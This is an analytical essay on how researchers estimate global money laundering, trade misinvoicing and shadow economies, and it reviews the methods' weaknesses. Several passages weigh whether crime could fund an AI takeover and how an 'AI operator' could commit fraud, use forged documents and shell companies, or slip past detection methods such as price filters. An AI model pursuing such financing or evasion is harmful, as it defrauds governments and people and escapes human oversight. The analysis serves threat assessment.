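John Walker made the best-known attempt to calculate laundering without starting from drug sales. In 1995 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit, commissioned him to estimate laundering in Australia, and he later extended his method to about 220 countries and territories.

He first estimates what crime earns in each country from the number of offences and the average sum involved. Victim surveys help because they ask people what a crime cost them and whether they reported it. He then estimates how much of the proceeds criminals launder, relying heavily on the judgement of police and other experts. This step is very uncertain, and in his first Australian work the share could be anywhere from 5 to 76 percent. Finally, he estimates where the money goes using a gravity model, as UNODC later did for cocaine money.

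Economists borrowed the gravity model from physics to predict trade, which tends to be greatest between large economies that are close together. Walker kept distance and assumed that wealth and bank secrecy attract launderers, while corruption and conflict put them off. A simplified form is:

*money sent from i to j = Mᵢ × (Aⱼ / Dᵢⱼ²) / Σₖ (Aₖ / Dᵢₖ²)*

*Mᵢ* is the amount that criminals in country *i* need to launder, *Aⱼ* is the attractiveness of country *j*, and *Dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them. The sum in the denominator covers every possible destination. Suppose criminals have $10 billion to launder and two places to send it, one with an attractiveness of 6 at a distance of 1 and the other with an attractiveness of 8 at a distance of 2. Dividing each attractiveness by the square of the distance gives 6 and 2, so the first place receives $7.5 billion and the second $2.5 billion. If the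 modeller gives distance less weight by not squaring it, the results are 6 and 4, and the places receive $6 billion and $4 billion.

The total is $10 billion in both cases. The gravity equation divides up a sum calculated in the first two steps from crime counts, average takings and expert opinion, so its resemblance to a well-tested trade model is not evidence for the world total.

The equation's original weights on attractiveness and distance were also an "ad-hoc guess", according to *Estimating money laundering flows with a gravity model-based simulation* (Ferwerda, van Saase and colleagues, 2020). Nobody could estimate them from data, because nobody had observed the flows they were meant to explain. The earlier versions also followed money only to its first foreign destination. Ferwerda and colleagues replaced the guess with weights estimated from suspicious transactions between the Netherlands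 and other countries from 2009 to 2014, then simulated later transfers as well. This was an improvement, but the data cover only flows into or out of the Netherlands that banks and others noticed. Ferwerda and colleagues also had to leave out bank secrecy, because the best index covered too few countries.

The original model gave a world total of $2.85 trillion, about 9.5 percent of GDP and nearly twice the top of the IMF's range. In *How Big is Global Money Laundering?*, Walker (1999) defended the model on the grounds that it closely "predicts" a range of expert assessments. This is a weak test because the model itself relies on expert opinion, and the experts may have based their views on the same published figures.

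Walker's later revisions show how much depends on the first step. His estimate of criminal proceeds in Australia fell from about 2.8 percent of GDP in 1998 to 1.5 percent in 2003, mainly because he cut the figure for fraud from A$6.7–13.8 billion to A$3–3.5 billion. Both Australian estimates cover the same thing, but his two world totals are not directly comparable because the later one covers less than all laundering. It put the proceeds of organised crime worldwide at about $1 trillion for 2001, or 3.4 percent of GDP, and he reached it by looking for unusually large shadow economies.

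### The $4.4 trillion total

The most prominent recent estimate is much larger in dollars. Nasdaq Verafin's *2026 Global Financial Crime Report*, published in March 2026, puts illicit financial activity in 2025 at $4.4 trillion, or 3.8 percent of world GDP. That is $1.3 trillion more than in 2023, growth of 19.2 percent a year.

Celent, a research firm that serves the financial industry, built the model with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. They started with more than 500 global, regional and national estimates and extrapolated from them to countries without data. They then compared the result with global figures from bodies such as the IMF and the United Nations, and reconciled the two using economic data and crime indices. The sources include UNODC, so the model's agreement with the older percentages is partly a result of its inputs. The model excludes several countries, including Russia and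 Iran, and money moved as physical cash or cryptocurrency.

Nasdaq Verafin sells banks software for detecting financial crime and urges them in its report to invest in better technology, so a large and fast-growing total helps its business. UNODC thought Celent's 2002 estimate was likewise meant mainly to alert financial firms to the software and training they would need. Nasdaq Verafin's figure could still be right, but the commercial motive is a reason to want the calculation published in enough detail for others to repeat, and the company has published only an outline of its method.

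Some parts of the total are hard to reconcile with earlier work, though the total itself is not absurd. Nasdaq Verafin attributes $1.1 trillion to drug trafficking. In 2011 UNODC considered $200 billion to $400 billion a reasonable range for the whole drug market, and rejected a published figure of $910 billion as clearly too high. Double counting may explain part of the difference, since Celent counts money both when it enters the banking system and when it leaves. About $2.8 trillion of the $4.4 trillion is in a remaining category that combines organised crime, fraud, corruption and other offences, so outsiders have little to check.

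The growth rate is less credible than the total. At 19.2 percent a year, financial crime would double about every four years. Working backwards from $4.4 trillion at that rate gives about $265 billion for 2009, less than UNODC's estimate for drugs alone. If UNODC's $1.6 trillion for 2009 and Nasdaq Verafin's implied $3.1 trillion for 2023 are both roughly right, growth averaged less than 5 percent a year over that period and would have had to jump to 19 percent for the next two years.

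Some crimes could grow that fast. Online scams are spreading, and Nasdaq Verafin says that criminals have taken up AI quickly. But its figures for fraud losses, which victims and banks at least partly report, rose by 9.2 percent a year. The larger increase would require drug money to have grown by 37 percent in two years and human trafficking by more than half. Celent also adjusted older data upward to allow for "technological advances that abet financial crime", so some of the growth may be an assumption of the model.

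### Whether anyone should try

Critics of these estimates doubt that anyone can measure laundering well, and some doubt that even an accurate figure would be useful.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, point out that the law in many places treats it as laundering when a criminal deposits the proceeds in a bank account under his own name, even though this disguises nothing. Many criminals who do disguise their money do it themselves. In fraud, the disguise is often part of the crime, since the false invoice used to take the money also explains where it came from. Using the legal definition of laundering instead of the ordinary one can therefore greatly raise an estimate even if criminals' behavior is unchanged.

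Reuter, in *Anti-money laundering overkill?*, says that people quote the IMF's range "without serious support". He puts laundering at several hundred billion dollars a year and thinks it unlikely to reach a trillion. His main reason is that low-level sellers, who launder little, take most of the revenue from cocaine and heroin. Two percent of world GDP was about $800 billion at the time. His figure is also a guess, as he acknowledges, but it shows that an informed critic could estimate laundering at about 1 percent of GDP.

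Van Duyne warned that politics could encourage inflated estimates, and suggested that records of returning banknotes would be a more solid starting point. Cash that criminals carry abroad to launder must eventually return to the country that issued it, so these records could set an upper limit on laundering in one national economy. American officials have similarly used returning banknotes to estimate that smugglers took at least $17 billion a year from the United States into Mexico in 2003 and 2004. The method only covers cash trades in one currency, so it would miss schemes paid by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, the kinds of fraud an AI operator would be most likely to commit.

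Ferwerda (2023), in *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?*, quotes Reuter's later, stronger view that knowing the total "serves no important policy purpose". Laundering controls aim to reduce drug trafficking, terrorism and corruption. If governments judged agencies by the amount of laundering, the agencies would pursue easy cases that do little to reduce those crimes. Reuter also criticised Walker's reliance on a survey of fraud experts to which only a tenth responded.

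Ferwerda, who has built such models, accepts most of the technical criticism. He thinks current estimates can show whether laundering runs to millions or billions, but not whether a policy has reduced it. He still wants researchers to keep making estimates, because governments need some idea of a problem's size before deciding how much to spend on it, and because building an estimate can reveal how criminals behave. He compares this work to measuring unemployment, which statisticians first tried around 1880. They did not have widely accepted methods until the late 1930s.

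The comparison is encouraging, but launderers have far more reason than unemployed people to hide from a survey. Drug estimates improved largely because researchers found things they could observe directly, such as coca and opium poppy fields in satellite images. Better laundering estimates probably depend on finding something similarly observable for fraud and other crimes that don't involve crops. Until then, Ferwerda's case for continuing the research is good, and so is Reuter's for not basing decisions on its results.

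### The range in today's dollars

World GDP in 2026 is about $128 trillion, so 2 to 5 percent is $2.6 trillion to $6.4 trillion. The table applies the other percentages to the same base. Reuter's percentage is based on reading "several hundred billion" as $300 billion to $500 billion in an economy of $40 trillion.

| Estimate | Share of world GDP | Share applied to $128 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Camdessus, money laundered | 2 to 5% | $2.6 to $6.4 trillion |
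| Nasdaq Verafin, illicit financial activity | 3.8% | $4.9 trillion |
| UNODC, available for laundering from all crime | 2.7% (2.1 to 4.0%) | $3.5 trillion ($2.7 to $5.1 trillion) |
| UNODC, available for laundering from transnational organised crime | 1% | $1.3 trillion |
| Reuter, money laundered | 0.75 to 1.25% | $1.0 to $1.6 trillion |

These are conversions, not new measurements, and they assume that crime has kept pace with the economy, which it does not always do. In the United States, criminal income excluding tax evasion fell from 4 percent of GDP in 1985 to 2.3 percent in 2000, partly because people spent less on drugs.

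Even the lowest estimates put the total at about $1 trillion a year, which supports the first premise of the argument that crime could pay for an AI takeover. An operator that handled 1 percent of the money would move between $10 billion and $64 billion a year, depending on which estimate is right. The totals don't show whether one operator could handle that much, or how much of it the operator would keep.

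They also include a great deal of money that a computer program would struggle to earn, such as drug money, because someone has to grow the drugs, carry them and hand them to the buyer. A program could commit fraud more easily. The national estimates of fraud that UNODC collected range from 0.3 to 1 percent of GDP and average 0.5 percent, which would be about $640 billion a year at today's world GDP.

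## Estimates from mismatched trade records

Estimates of laundered money rely heavily on expert opinion, but another group of estimates starts from public official records. The exporting and importing countries should each record a legal shipment in their trade statistics. If a trader lies to only one of the two customs offices, the records disagree. Analysts add up these differences and treat the total as an estimate of trade misinvoicing.

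Statisticians have compared trade records in this way since the nineteenth century. Global Financial Integrity's founder, Baker (2016), writes in *Magnitudes versus Methodologies?* that the group was the first to do it for all developing countries at once. Its totals have passed a trillion dollars a year. Most of the dispute over them is about how much of the gap is fraud and how much is ordinary trade that two countries recorded differently.

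### How the comparison works

The two entries should differ a little even when everyone is honest. Exporting countries usually value goods at the port of departure, while importing countries add the freight and insurance it took to bring them in. UNCTAD's *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries* (2016) follows a common practice and assumes that these costs add 10 percent. The gap for one product and one pair of countries is then:

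*gap = M − X × (1 + f)*

*M* is the value the importing country records, *X* is the value the exporting country records, and *f* is the allowance for freight and insurance. A positive gap, meaning that *M* exceeds *X* after adjusting for *f*, suggests that the exporter understated the price or the importer overstated it. Either can leave money abroad. A negative gap suggests that the exporter overstated the price, which may be done to collect an export subsidy, or that the importer understated it, which may be done to pay less import duty.

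An example from Forstater (2017), in *Gaps in Trade Data ≠ Criminal Money Laundering*, shows how much depends on *f*. Iron ore from Latin America or West Africa sold for about $60 a ton at a Chinese port, of which about $9 was freight, so an honest exporter would have declared $51. For a million tons, the exporting country records $51 million and the importing country $60 million. Nobody has lied, and the right allowance is 17.6 percent. Other allowances give these results:

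| Freight allowance | Expected import value | Gap | Apparent offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $53.6 million | $6.4 million | Understated exports |
| 10% | $56.1 million | $3.9 million | Understated exports |
| 15% | $58.7 million | $1.3 million | Understated exports |
| 20% | $61.2 million | −$1.2 million | Overstated exports |

The usual allowance is too large for valuable goods. Copper sold for about $5,000 a ton when Forstater wrote, and shipping it cost tens of dollars. If freight is $50, a 10 percent allowance is $450 too high, and every correctly priced ton looks overpriced by that amount. She suggests that this could explain why UNCTAD found $44.4 billion of overstated copper exports from Chile.

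Baker replied that his organisation had tried allowances of 5 and 15 percent and that neither changed its totals much. This is plausible for a total that includes gaps in both directions, because a larger allowance shrinks the positive gaps and widens the negative ones. The total can stay steady even when many of the individual gaps are wrong. The organisation has since replaced the fixed allowance with a model of freight and insurance costs. This is an improvement, but it addresses only one of the method's problems.

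### The totals

Global Financial Integrity's *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in 134 Developing Countries 2009-2018* identifies $1.6 trillion in mismatches between developing countries' trade records and those of all their trading partners in 2018, including $835 billion in trade with 36 advanced economies. The organisation has long favoured comparisons with advanced economies because it considers their customs offices more transparent and technically capable, according to Devex's *Often overlooked, trade misinvoicing puts dent on growth and development*.

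Global Financial Integrity's newest editions, published in 2026, are regional and run to 2022. *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia (2013–2022)* covers the largest region, where China alone had gaps of $6.96 trillion over the decade. *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in the Western Hemisphere (2013–2022)* covers Latin America and the Caribbean. AMLP Forum's *GFI finds that trade-related illicit financial flows from Africa remained extraordinarily high* reports the total for sub-Saharan Africa.

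| Year | Trade covered | Total of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 developing countries with 36 advanced economies | $835 billion |
| 2018 | 134 developing countries with all partners | $1.6 trillion |
| 2022 | Developing Asia with all partners | $1.69 trillion |
| 2022 | Latin America and the Caribbean with all partners | $473 billion |
| 2022 | Sub-Saharan Africa with all partners | $153 billion |

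The three regional figures for 2022 add up to $2.3 trillion, but this is not a new world total because it leaves out developing Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and counts some gaps twice. A mismatch between Chinese and Brazilian records counts toward both the Asian and the Latin American figures. The Asian figure also appears to be the sum of the country totals, so a mismatch between China and Thailand would count once for each country.

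The regional editions also contain mistakes. The Latin American edition gives a total of about $210 billion for the decade's gaps with advanced economies, but its figures for Argentina, Peru and Chile alone add up to nearly $300 billion.

Global Financial Integrity describes its totals inconsistently, and its method supports only the more cautious description. The Asian edition calls the gaps "risk indicators" and warns against treating them as a measure of proven illicit proceeds. A few pages later, it describes trillions of dollars as smuggled out, laundered or lost to governments. The organization's *Trade Integrity* (2024) omits the warning and refers to an estimated $1.6 trillion of misinvoicing "each year".

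### Copper that never reached Switzerland

Goods often pass through a third country, or belong for a time to a company based in one, and the exporting and importing countries then record different trading partners. Zambian copper is the best-known case. Zambia's records showed Switzerland buying 51 percent of its copper exports, but Swiss records showed no copper arriving from Zambia. Swiss trading companies had bought the copper and sent it to other countries.

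Suppose Zambia records $100 million of copper exports to Switzerland, but the trader ships the copper to Germany, which records $110 million of imports from Zambia, including freight. The formula gives a gap of 0 − $110 million, or −$110 million, for Zambia and Switzerland, and $110 million − 0, or $110 million, for Zambia and Germany. The two gaps correctly cancel, because nobody misreported the trade. But an analyst who ignores the negative gap finds $110 million of understated exports, and one who adds the gaps ignoring their signs finds $220 million of misinvoicing.

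All three treatments have been used. The first version of UNCTAD's study, in July 2016, netted the gaps and found that Zambian exporters had overstated copper exports by $17.3 billion. The revised version, published that December after criticism, left out Switzerland and found $14.5 billion of understatement. Forstater objected that the exclusion removed half of the recorded exports but kept the matching imports in Germany and elsewhere. Global Financial Integrity's older method, "gross excluding reversals", set gaps in the unwanted direction to zero. Its *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Europe (2013–2022)* (2026) describes the current practice of taking the absolute difference, so that gaps in both directions add to the total.

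Baker argues that the gaps should not be netted because there is no such thing as "net crime". If one trader smuggles $10 million out of a country and another smuggles $10 million in, there are two crimes, and a net figure of zero would hide both. This is right about smuggling, but in the copper case both gaps come from one lawful shipment. National totals don't show which gaps are crimes, so netting removes some real crimes along with the false gaps, and adding up every gap includes the false ones.

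Global Financial Integrity's current method discards some false gaps by generally excluding exports that have no matching import record and imports that have no matching export record. This would exclude the invented copper shipment if it were the only trade between the countries. If Germany also bought some Zambian copper directly, both countries would have a record for that product, and the estimate would still include the extra $110 million.

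UNCTAD responded to the point about transit trade by asking why a country should record an export to a place where the goods never go. It argued that this practice makes it impossible to judge whether producers earn a fair share of the final price. That is a good reason to want better records, but it doesn't show that anyone moved money illegally.

### Gold under another name

In the same UNCTAD study, the economist Léonce Ndikumana claimed that "virtually all gold exported by South Africa leaves the country unreported". He put the discrepancy at $78.2 billion between 2000 and 2014, equal to 67 percent of the country's gold exports.

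The discrepancy arose largely because countries classified the same gold differently. Trade statistics distinguish monetary gold, which central banks and similar authorities hold as reserves, from non-monetary gold. Until 2011 South Africa classified most of its gold exports as monetary, while importing countries classified them as non-monetary. UNCTAD compared only the non-monetary figures. Eunomix, a consultancy hired by the South African Chamber of Mines, found that official statistics already accounted for three-quarters of the discrepancy. The mining companies stood to benefit from that result, and Eunomix's *A review of the UNCTAD study on trade misinvoicing* acknowledges that it was not peer reviewed, but the difference in classification is easy to check.

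UNCTAD's revised study cut the figure to $57.1 billion by ending the period it covered in 2010. In UNCTAD's *Significant discrepancies remain in commodity trading data* (2016), Janvier Nkurunziza, who supervised the work, withdrew the suggestion that traders had mostly intended to deceive, but maintained that the discrepancies were too large to come from simple error or differences of method. Forstater considered this circular, since the gold case had just shown that differences of method could produce a very large discrepancy.

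UNCTAD's stronger reply was that large differences remained even when it combined the two kinds of gold. But for most years up to 2010, South Africa's combined figures were higher than its partners', whereas unreported exports would have made them lower. UNCTAD could also fairly complain about the official statistics its critics recommended, because in September 2016, two months after the first version appeared, South Africa revised its total gold exports for 2000 to 2014 from about $34 billion to about $62 billion.

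Missing data also inflated the study's $24 billion estimate for South African silver and platinum. The United Nations trade database had no record of the country's platinum exports for 2000 and 2002, although South Africa's own statistics showed normal amounts. The study therefore counted several billion dollars of understated exports for those two years.

Classification errors can inflate a total even when both countries record every shipment. Suppose an exporting country records $300 million of pumps and $200 million of valves, but the importing country classifies $100 million of the pumps as valves. The importing country then records $200 million of pumps and $300 million of valves. Leaving freight aside, both countries record $500 million of trade, but the absolute gaps for the two goods add up to $200 million, or 40 percent of the trade.

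Timing is a smaller problem. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are recorded as exports in one year and imports in the next, but UNCTAD argues that shipments carried over from the previous year roughly offset those carried into the next. This holds when trade is steady. If monthly exports grow from $100 million one December to $150 million the next, a one-month voyage leaves a gap of $50 million in that year's records. Prices moved sharply in 2021 and 2022, the years of the record regional totals, so shipping delays probably added something to those totals.

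### Signs that the totals measure something else

The gaps are similar across countries that have little in common. They average 20.3 percent of trade in developing Asia, 20.6 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 23.0 percent in developing Europe. Global Financial Integrity ranks Poland first in the European edition at 25.8 percent and Hungary second at 25.2 percent, just ahead of Kyrgyzstan. It attributes the narrow range to shared weaknesses in how governments monitor trade.

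Recording differences seem a more likely explanation. Poland and Hungary belong to the European Union, whose members charge each other no customs duties, so traders there lack one of the most common motives for misstating prices, though they can still cheat on value-added tax. Their goods also move through supply chains that cross several borders, and Nitsch (2016) explains in *Trade Misinvoicing* how shipping through European ports creates false gaps between countries' trade records. For example, an exporter outside the Union sends a container to Antwerp and records a sale to Belgium. If the owner decides on the way to sell the goods in another member country, that country records the import.

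Nitsch, an economist at Darmstadt University of Technology, also examined how changes in Global Financial Integrity's methods affected its estimates. The organisation put total illicit outflows from developing countries in 2003 at $569 billion in its 2008 edition and $297 billion in its 2014 edition. Most of the reduction came from a new way of using balance-of-payments data. The estimate of misinvoicing in Russia for 2009 rose from about $7 billion to $123 billion when the organisation began comparing records country by country instead of with the world as a whole. China's estimate fell by nearly $200 billion in a revision that also allowed for goods re-exported through Hong Kong. Despite these changes, the headline estimate for the most recent year stayed near $1 trillion.

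The Hong Kong adjustment improved the Chinese figure, but an estimate that changes seventeenfold for the same year's trade depends more on the choice of method than on anything traders did. In *Trillion Dollar Estimate*, Nitsch concluded that the results had "no substantive meaning".

Errors in trade data distort misinvoicing estimates proportionally more than they distort measures of total trade. If recorded trade is off by 2 percent, it is still a fairly good measure of trade. But a misinvoicing estimate is the difference between two large numbers, so the same error may make up a large part of it. This weakens Baker's comparison with other economic data, including GDP, which all contain errors and which governments use anyway.

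He also argues that the true amount could be higher than the estimates. The method misses invoices that buyer and seller falsify in the same way, misstated prices for services, and cash carried across borders, so Global Financial Integrity calls its figures a probable lower bound. Nitsch replies that leaving out some fraud does not make an estimate too low if the estimate also counts a great deal of honest trade as fraud.

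Baker's last defence is that precision doesn't matter, because sensible policy would be the same whether perfect data put illicit outflows at $500 billion, $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion. This is reasonable for someone urging governments to improve their customs offices, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much an operator could buy.

### The official indicator

Governments have since agreed on how to produce their own figures for United Nations indicator 16.4.1, which measures illicit financial flows. The indicator tracks the Sustainable Development Goals' target of reducing these flows by 2030. UNCTAD develops the methods for tax and commercial flows, and UNODC develops those for crime.

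For commercial flows, UNCTAD's methods include a refined comparison of partner records and a price filter, which flags shipments with unit prices far outside the normal range. National statisticians can apply both to individual customs declarations, which outside researchers rarely see. Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 telephones worth $200 each. Declaring them at $50 each would trigger the filter, but declaring 250 telephones at $200 each would not, although the declared total is $50,000 either way. The filter only works when the trader falsifies the value or the quantity but not both. For criminal flows, the statisticians start from the illegal activity itself.

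According to UNCTAD, 22 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America tested selected methods between 2018 and 2022. Their results cannot be added into a world total because they did not all measure the same kinds of flow. UNCTAD lists criminal activities for Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru, tax and commercial flows for the African countries, and both for the Asian group.

UNCTAD's latest *SDG Pulse* figures put trade-related illicit flows at 5 to 30 percent of official goods trade in many of the African pilot countries. In Namibia, these flows exceeded 8 percent of GDP in 2022. The top of the range is as high as Global Financial Integrity's ratios, which gives defenders of those ratios some support. However, methods that compare partner records can share the same faults, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The bottom of the range suggests that examining a country's records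 more closely can sometimes bring the estimate well below a quarter of trade.

### Whose money it is

An AI operator could obtain little of the money in these totals, even if all of it came from false invoices, because the money usually belongs to the traders who falsified them.

Suppose a mining company sells ore worth $10 million, invoices it at $8 million, and has the buyer pay the other $2 million into an account abroad. The owner has hidden $2 million from the tax office and may have evaded currency controls, but he already owned the ore, and a newcomer would have to own a mine to do the same.

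When an importer understates the value of goods to avoid duty, the gap in the trade records is much larger than the importer's gain. If goods worth $10 million face a 10 percent duty and the importer declares $8 million, the gap is $2 million but the importer saves only $200,000. If the entire $1.6 trillion gap for 2018 came from this kind of fraud at this rate, the gain would be $160 billion, shared among importers who all had real goods to sell.

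The totals mostly exclude legal tax planning by multinational companies, although people often assume otherwise. A company that shifts profit by charging its own subsidiary a high price normally reports that price to both customs offices, so no gap appears. Global Financial Integrity nevertheless suggests profit shifting as a possible reason for Malaysia's large gaps. *Illicit Financial Flows, Trade Misinvoicing, and Multinational Tax Avoidance* (Forstater, 2018) warns against conflating profit shifting with trade misinvoicing.

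Some misinvoicing brings in money that the trader never had. In the early 1980s, Turkey offered exporters tax rebates and cheap credit, and some of them inflated their invoices or declared exports that never happened. Claiming value-added tax refunds on invented shipments works similarly, and an AI that could forge documents and run shell companies might be good at it. The income would be only the rebate, a fraction of the declared value, and the government paying it can ask to see the goods. This income is better counted with other fraud.

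Criminals also use false invoices to launder money they have already made. In the Black Market Peso Exchange, drug traffickers use mispriced trade to turn dollars earned abroad into money they can spend at home. Those dollars are drug revenue, so adding the trade gap to an estimate of drug sales would count them twice. An AI operator with money from fraud might move it in the same way. Legitimate trade produces so many gaps that a few more would be hard to spot, but the operator would still need a company that trades real goods and a partner abroad willing to sign the other invoice.

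## The shadow economy as an outer limit

The shadow economy is larger than any of the totals for laundering or false invoicing. The newest global estimate is 11.8 percent of world GDP, which would be about $15 trillion in 2026. Criminals hide their income too, but whether this total includes all of it depends on how economists calculate the figure and what they count.

In the IMF working paper *Shadow Economies Around the World*, Medina and Schneider (2018) try to leave out crime and count only lawful production that people conceal, but they acknowledge that estimates for whole economies usually can't separate the two. One reason is that many of these estimates rely on data about cash, which don't show whether the money came from drug dealing or from unregistered plastering work.

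### Inferring hidden income from cash

The cash method began with Philip Cagan's observation in 1958 that Americans had held more cash relative to bank deposits during the Second World War. Economists had expected people to hold less as economies grew and banking improved. Cagan concluded that Americans were using cash to hide income from the tax office, and he estimated unreported income in 1945 at 9 to 10 percent of GDP (Feige, 2016, *Reflections on the Meaning and Measurement of Unobserved Economies*).

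Vito Tanzi of the IMF developed the version that most later studies use. The economist first estimates how the demand for cash depends on ordinary influences, such as incomes, interest rates and the spread of bank cards, and on reasons to hide income, such as high taxes. The next step is to calculate how much cash people would hold if those reasons were absent or minimal. The economist treats the rest as cash used for hidden transactions, and multiplies it by the amount of income that each dollar supports in a year:

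*hidden income = (actual cash − predicted cash without the reasons to hide) × velocity*

Suppose people hold $100 billion in cash and the equation predicts that they would hold $80 billion if taxes were minimal. If each of the extra 20 billion dollars supports $5 of income a year, hidden income is $100 billion, or 10 percent of GDP in a $1 trillion economy. If cash circulates twice as fast among people who are hiding income, the estimate doubles to 20 percent. Nobody can observe this speed, so economists usually assume that it is the same as in the official economy. Many also assume that there was no hidden activity in some base year. If there was some, the estimate is too low.

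Such assumptions help explain why early results varied so widely. In Finance & Development, Quirk reported ranges of 4 to 33 percent of GDP for the United States, 1 to 15 percent for Britain, 2 to 11 percent for Germany and 10 to 33 percent for Italy. His list also included estimates built up crime by crime.

Quirk also compared 19 industrial countries and found that more crime went with more demand for cash in the early 1980s, but with less by the early 1990s. He thought launderers had moved to other financial instruments and possibly to barter. If he was right, an estimate of crime based on demand for cash could fall when crime rises.

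### Inferring it from causes and effects

The other main method, the multiple-indicators multiple-causes model, or MIMIC, comes from psychology and social science, where researchers use similar models for things they can't observe directly. It treats the shadow economy as an unobserved variable with two sets of observable companions. The causes include taxes, unemployment and regulation. The indicators are its supposed effects, such as more cash in circulation and fewer people in official work. In simplified form, the model has two parts:

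*shadow economy = γ₁ × cause₁ + γ₂ × cause₂ + … + error*

*each indicator = λ × shadow economy + error*

A computer finds the values of *γ* and *λ* that best fit the observed causes and indicators. But the data contain no measurement of the shadow economy itself, so they cannot determine its units. If a researcher doubles every value of the unobserved variable, doubles each *γ* and halves each *λ*, the model fits exactly as well as before. The model can therefore produce an index that rises and falls, but not the size of the shadow economy as a percentage of GDP.

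To get a percentage, researchers take the level for one year from another study and scale the index to match it. The index can be negative, so they sometimes have to add a constant first. Suppose the index is −1 in 2000 and 1 in 2010, and another study puts the shadow economy at 20 percent of GDP in 2000. If the researcher adds 2, the index goes from 1 to 3, and the estimate for 2010 is 60 percent. If the researcher adds 11, the index goes from 10 to 12, and the estimate is 24 percent.

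These borrowed levels can make estimates seem more independent than they are. *The Long Shadow of Informality*, a 2022 World Bank book, took its starting values for 2000 from earlier studies by Friedrich Schneider, so its estimates can't confirm his levels. Medina and Schneider describe a calibration that takes its starting values from the cash method. Cash is also one of the model's indicators, so a fault in the cash evidence can affect the result twice.

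Polish economists led by Piotr Dybka combined the two methods in 2017 and checked how much each contributed. The cash method accounted for 97 to 98 percent of the variation in their estimates. Medina and Schneider acknowledge that this raises the question of what the MIMIC model adds.

### The estimates

Medina and Schneider applied the model to 158 countries from 1991 to 2015 and found an average shadow economy of 31.9 percent of GDP. Country averages ranged from 7.2 percent in Switzerland and 8.3 percent in the United States to more than 60 percent in Georgia, Bolivia and Zimbabwe. The 31.9 percent average gives Zimbabwe the same weight as the United States, so multiplying it by world GDP would not correctly estimate the global shadow economy.

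The 11.8 percent figure is weighted by the size of each economy. It comes from *Shadow economy exposed* (2025), a report by the accounting and consulting firm EY that applied a refined cash method to 131 countries from 2000 to 2023. Dybka helped coordinate the work. The simple average across countries in 2023 was higher, at 19.3 percent, because shadow economies tend to be larger in poorer countries.

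That average had fallen from 26.1 percent in 2000, but the shadow economy's share of world GDP had hardly changed from 12.0 percent. Shadow economies shrank in most countries, while countries with relatively large ones came to produce more of the world's output.

*Emerging from the shadows, the shadow economy to 2025*, by the accountancy body ACCA, predicted that the shadow economy would be 21 percent of world GDP in 2025, much higher than EY's percentage. At 2026 output, the difference is about $12 trillion a year, more than twice Nasdaq Verafin's figure for all illicit financial activity.

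The methods can even disagree about which of two neighbouring countries has the larger shadow economy. Medina and Schneider compare results for the Baltic countries in 2015, as percentages of GDP:

| Method | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 23.5 | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| MIMIC, adjusted for double counting | 15.3 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Survey of company managers | 14.9 | 21.3 | 15.0 |
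| Survey of residents | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 |

Latvia has the smallest shadow economy of the three according to the model and the largest according to company managers. The managers' ranking has since changed, and Lithuania has the largest for 2025, at 23.6 percent, according to *Latvia’s shadow economy remains high* (2026) from SSE Riga, the business school that runs the managers' index.

The double counting in the table arises partly because people who work off the books often buy their materials legally. If a builder charges $10,000 in cash for an extension and $4,000 of that pays for bricks from a shop that declares its sales, only $6,000 is hidden production. The model's estimate may also include smuggling, home repairs and help from neighbours. Medina and Schneider subtracted all these for Estonia and Germany, which left about 65 percent of the original estimate in both countries. They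 applied a similar reduction to other European countries without repeating the calculation for each one.

### Whether the model measures anything

In *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models* (2005), the econometrician Trevor Breusch examined the data transformations and calibration in three published applications of the method, two of them co-written by Schneider. He found the method "subjective and pliable in practice" and concluded that it was "unfit for the purpose".

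Dell'Anno and Schneider (2006), in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*, replied to his criticisms, particularly those of their earlier paper, and continued to defend the model. In later work, Schneider and Medina concede much of the point about calibration. They write that it is unclear which way of fixing the level is best, but they regard the objections as a reason to do more research, not to abandon the method.

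Medina and Schneider also tried to answer some of the critics with new data. Earlier versions had used GDP as both a cause and an indicator, so they replaced the GDP indicator with the brightness of countries at night, measured from space. This helps with the circularity, but night lights, like GDP, can't turn an index into a percentage.

For their other test, which did not use the index, they matched countries without survey-based estimates to similar ones among the 49 that had them. When they sorted countries into three broad groups by the size of their shadow economies, this method and the MIMIC model put a little over 60 percent of them in the same group. That is some evidence that the model can distinguish large shadow economies from small ones, but weak support for the exact percentages.

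Feige also complained that Schneider had not documented his estimates well enough for others to reproduce them. In *Comment on Feige's Paper* (2016), Schneider answered that his data were properly documented and that the same criticisms applied to Feige's own results.

Recent work has moved toward the critics on calibration. Asllani, Dell'Anno and Schneider (2024), in *Long-Run Estimates of the Global Informal Economies*, cover 152 countries from 1997 to 2022 and say that official national accounts offer the best values for calibration. This is probably an improvement, but it partly builds in any later agreement between the model and the national accounts.

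### The national accountants' figures

Statisticians who compile GDP try to include production that their ordinary sources miss. They correct for known under-reporting, carry out special surveys, and estimate the upper limit of hidden production in each industry. In 16 wealthy countries in 2011 and 2012, their adjustments ranged from 1 percent of GDP in Norway to 17.5 percent in Italy. Gyomai and van de Ven, who compiled these figures, found that Schneider's estimates were on average three times as large as the full adjustments and 6.7 times as large as the part that covers deliberately concealed production, which is closer to his definition.

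Medina and Schneider object that the gap narrows after they correct for double counting, and that the model's estimate is sometimes the lower one. In seven of eight African countries, the national accountants' figure was higher than the model's. In Guinea-Bissau, it was 53.4 percent, against the model's 37.6 percent. This is a fair answer to the charge that the model always exaggerates, but erring in both directions doesn't make the model more accurate. The official figures also have weaknesses. Asllani and colleagues point out that they often appear late, vary in quality between countries, and lack the detailed data outsiders would need to check them.

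Because of these adjustments, part of the shadow economy is already counted in GDP. Feige reports that American statisticians added $1.3 trillion for misreported income in 2011, roughly 8 percent of that year's GDP. If hidden activity is estimated at 11.8 percent of GDP, adding all of it to the official figure would therefore count some of it twice.

### The model applied to organised crime

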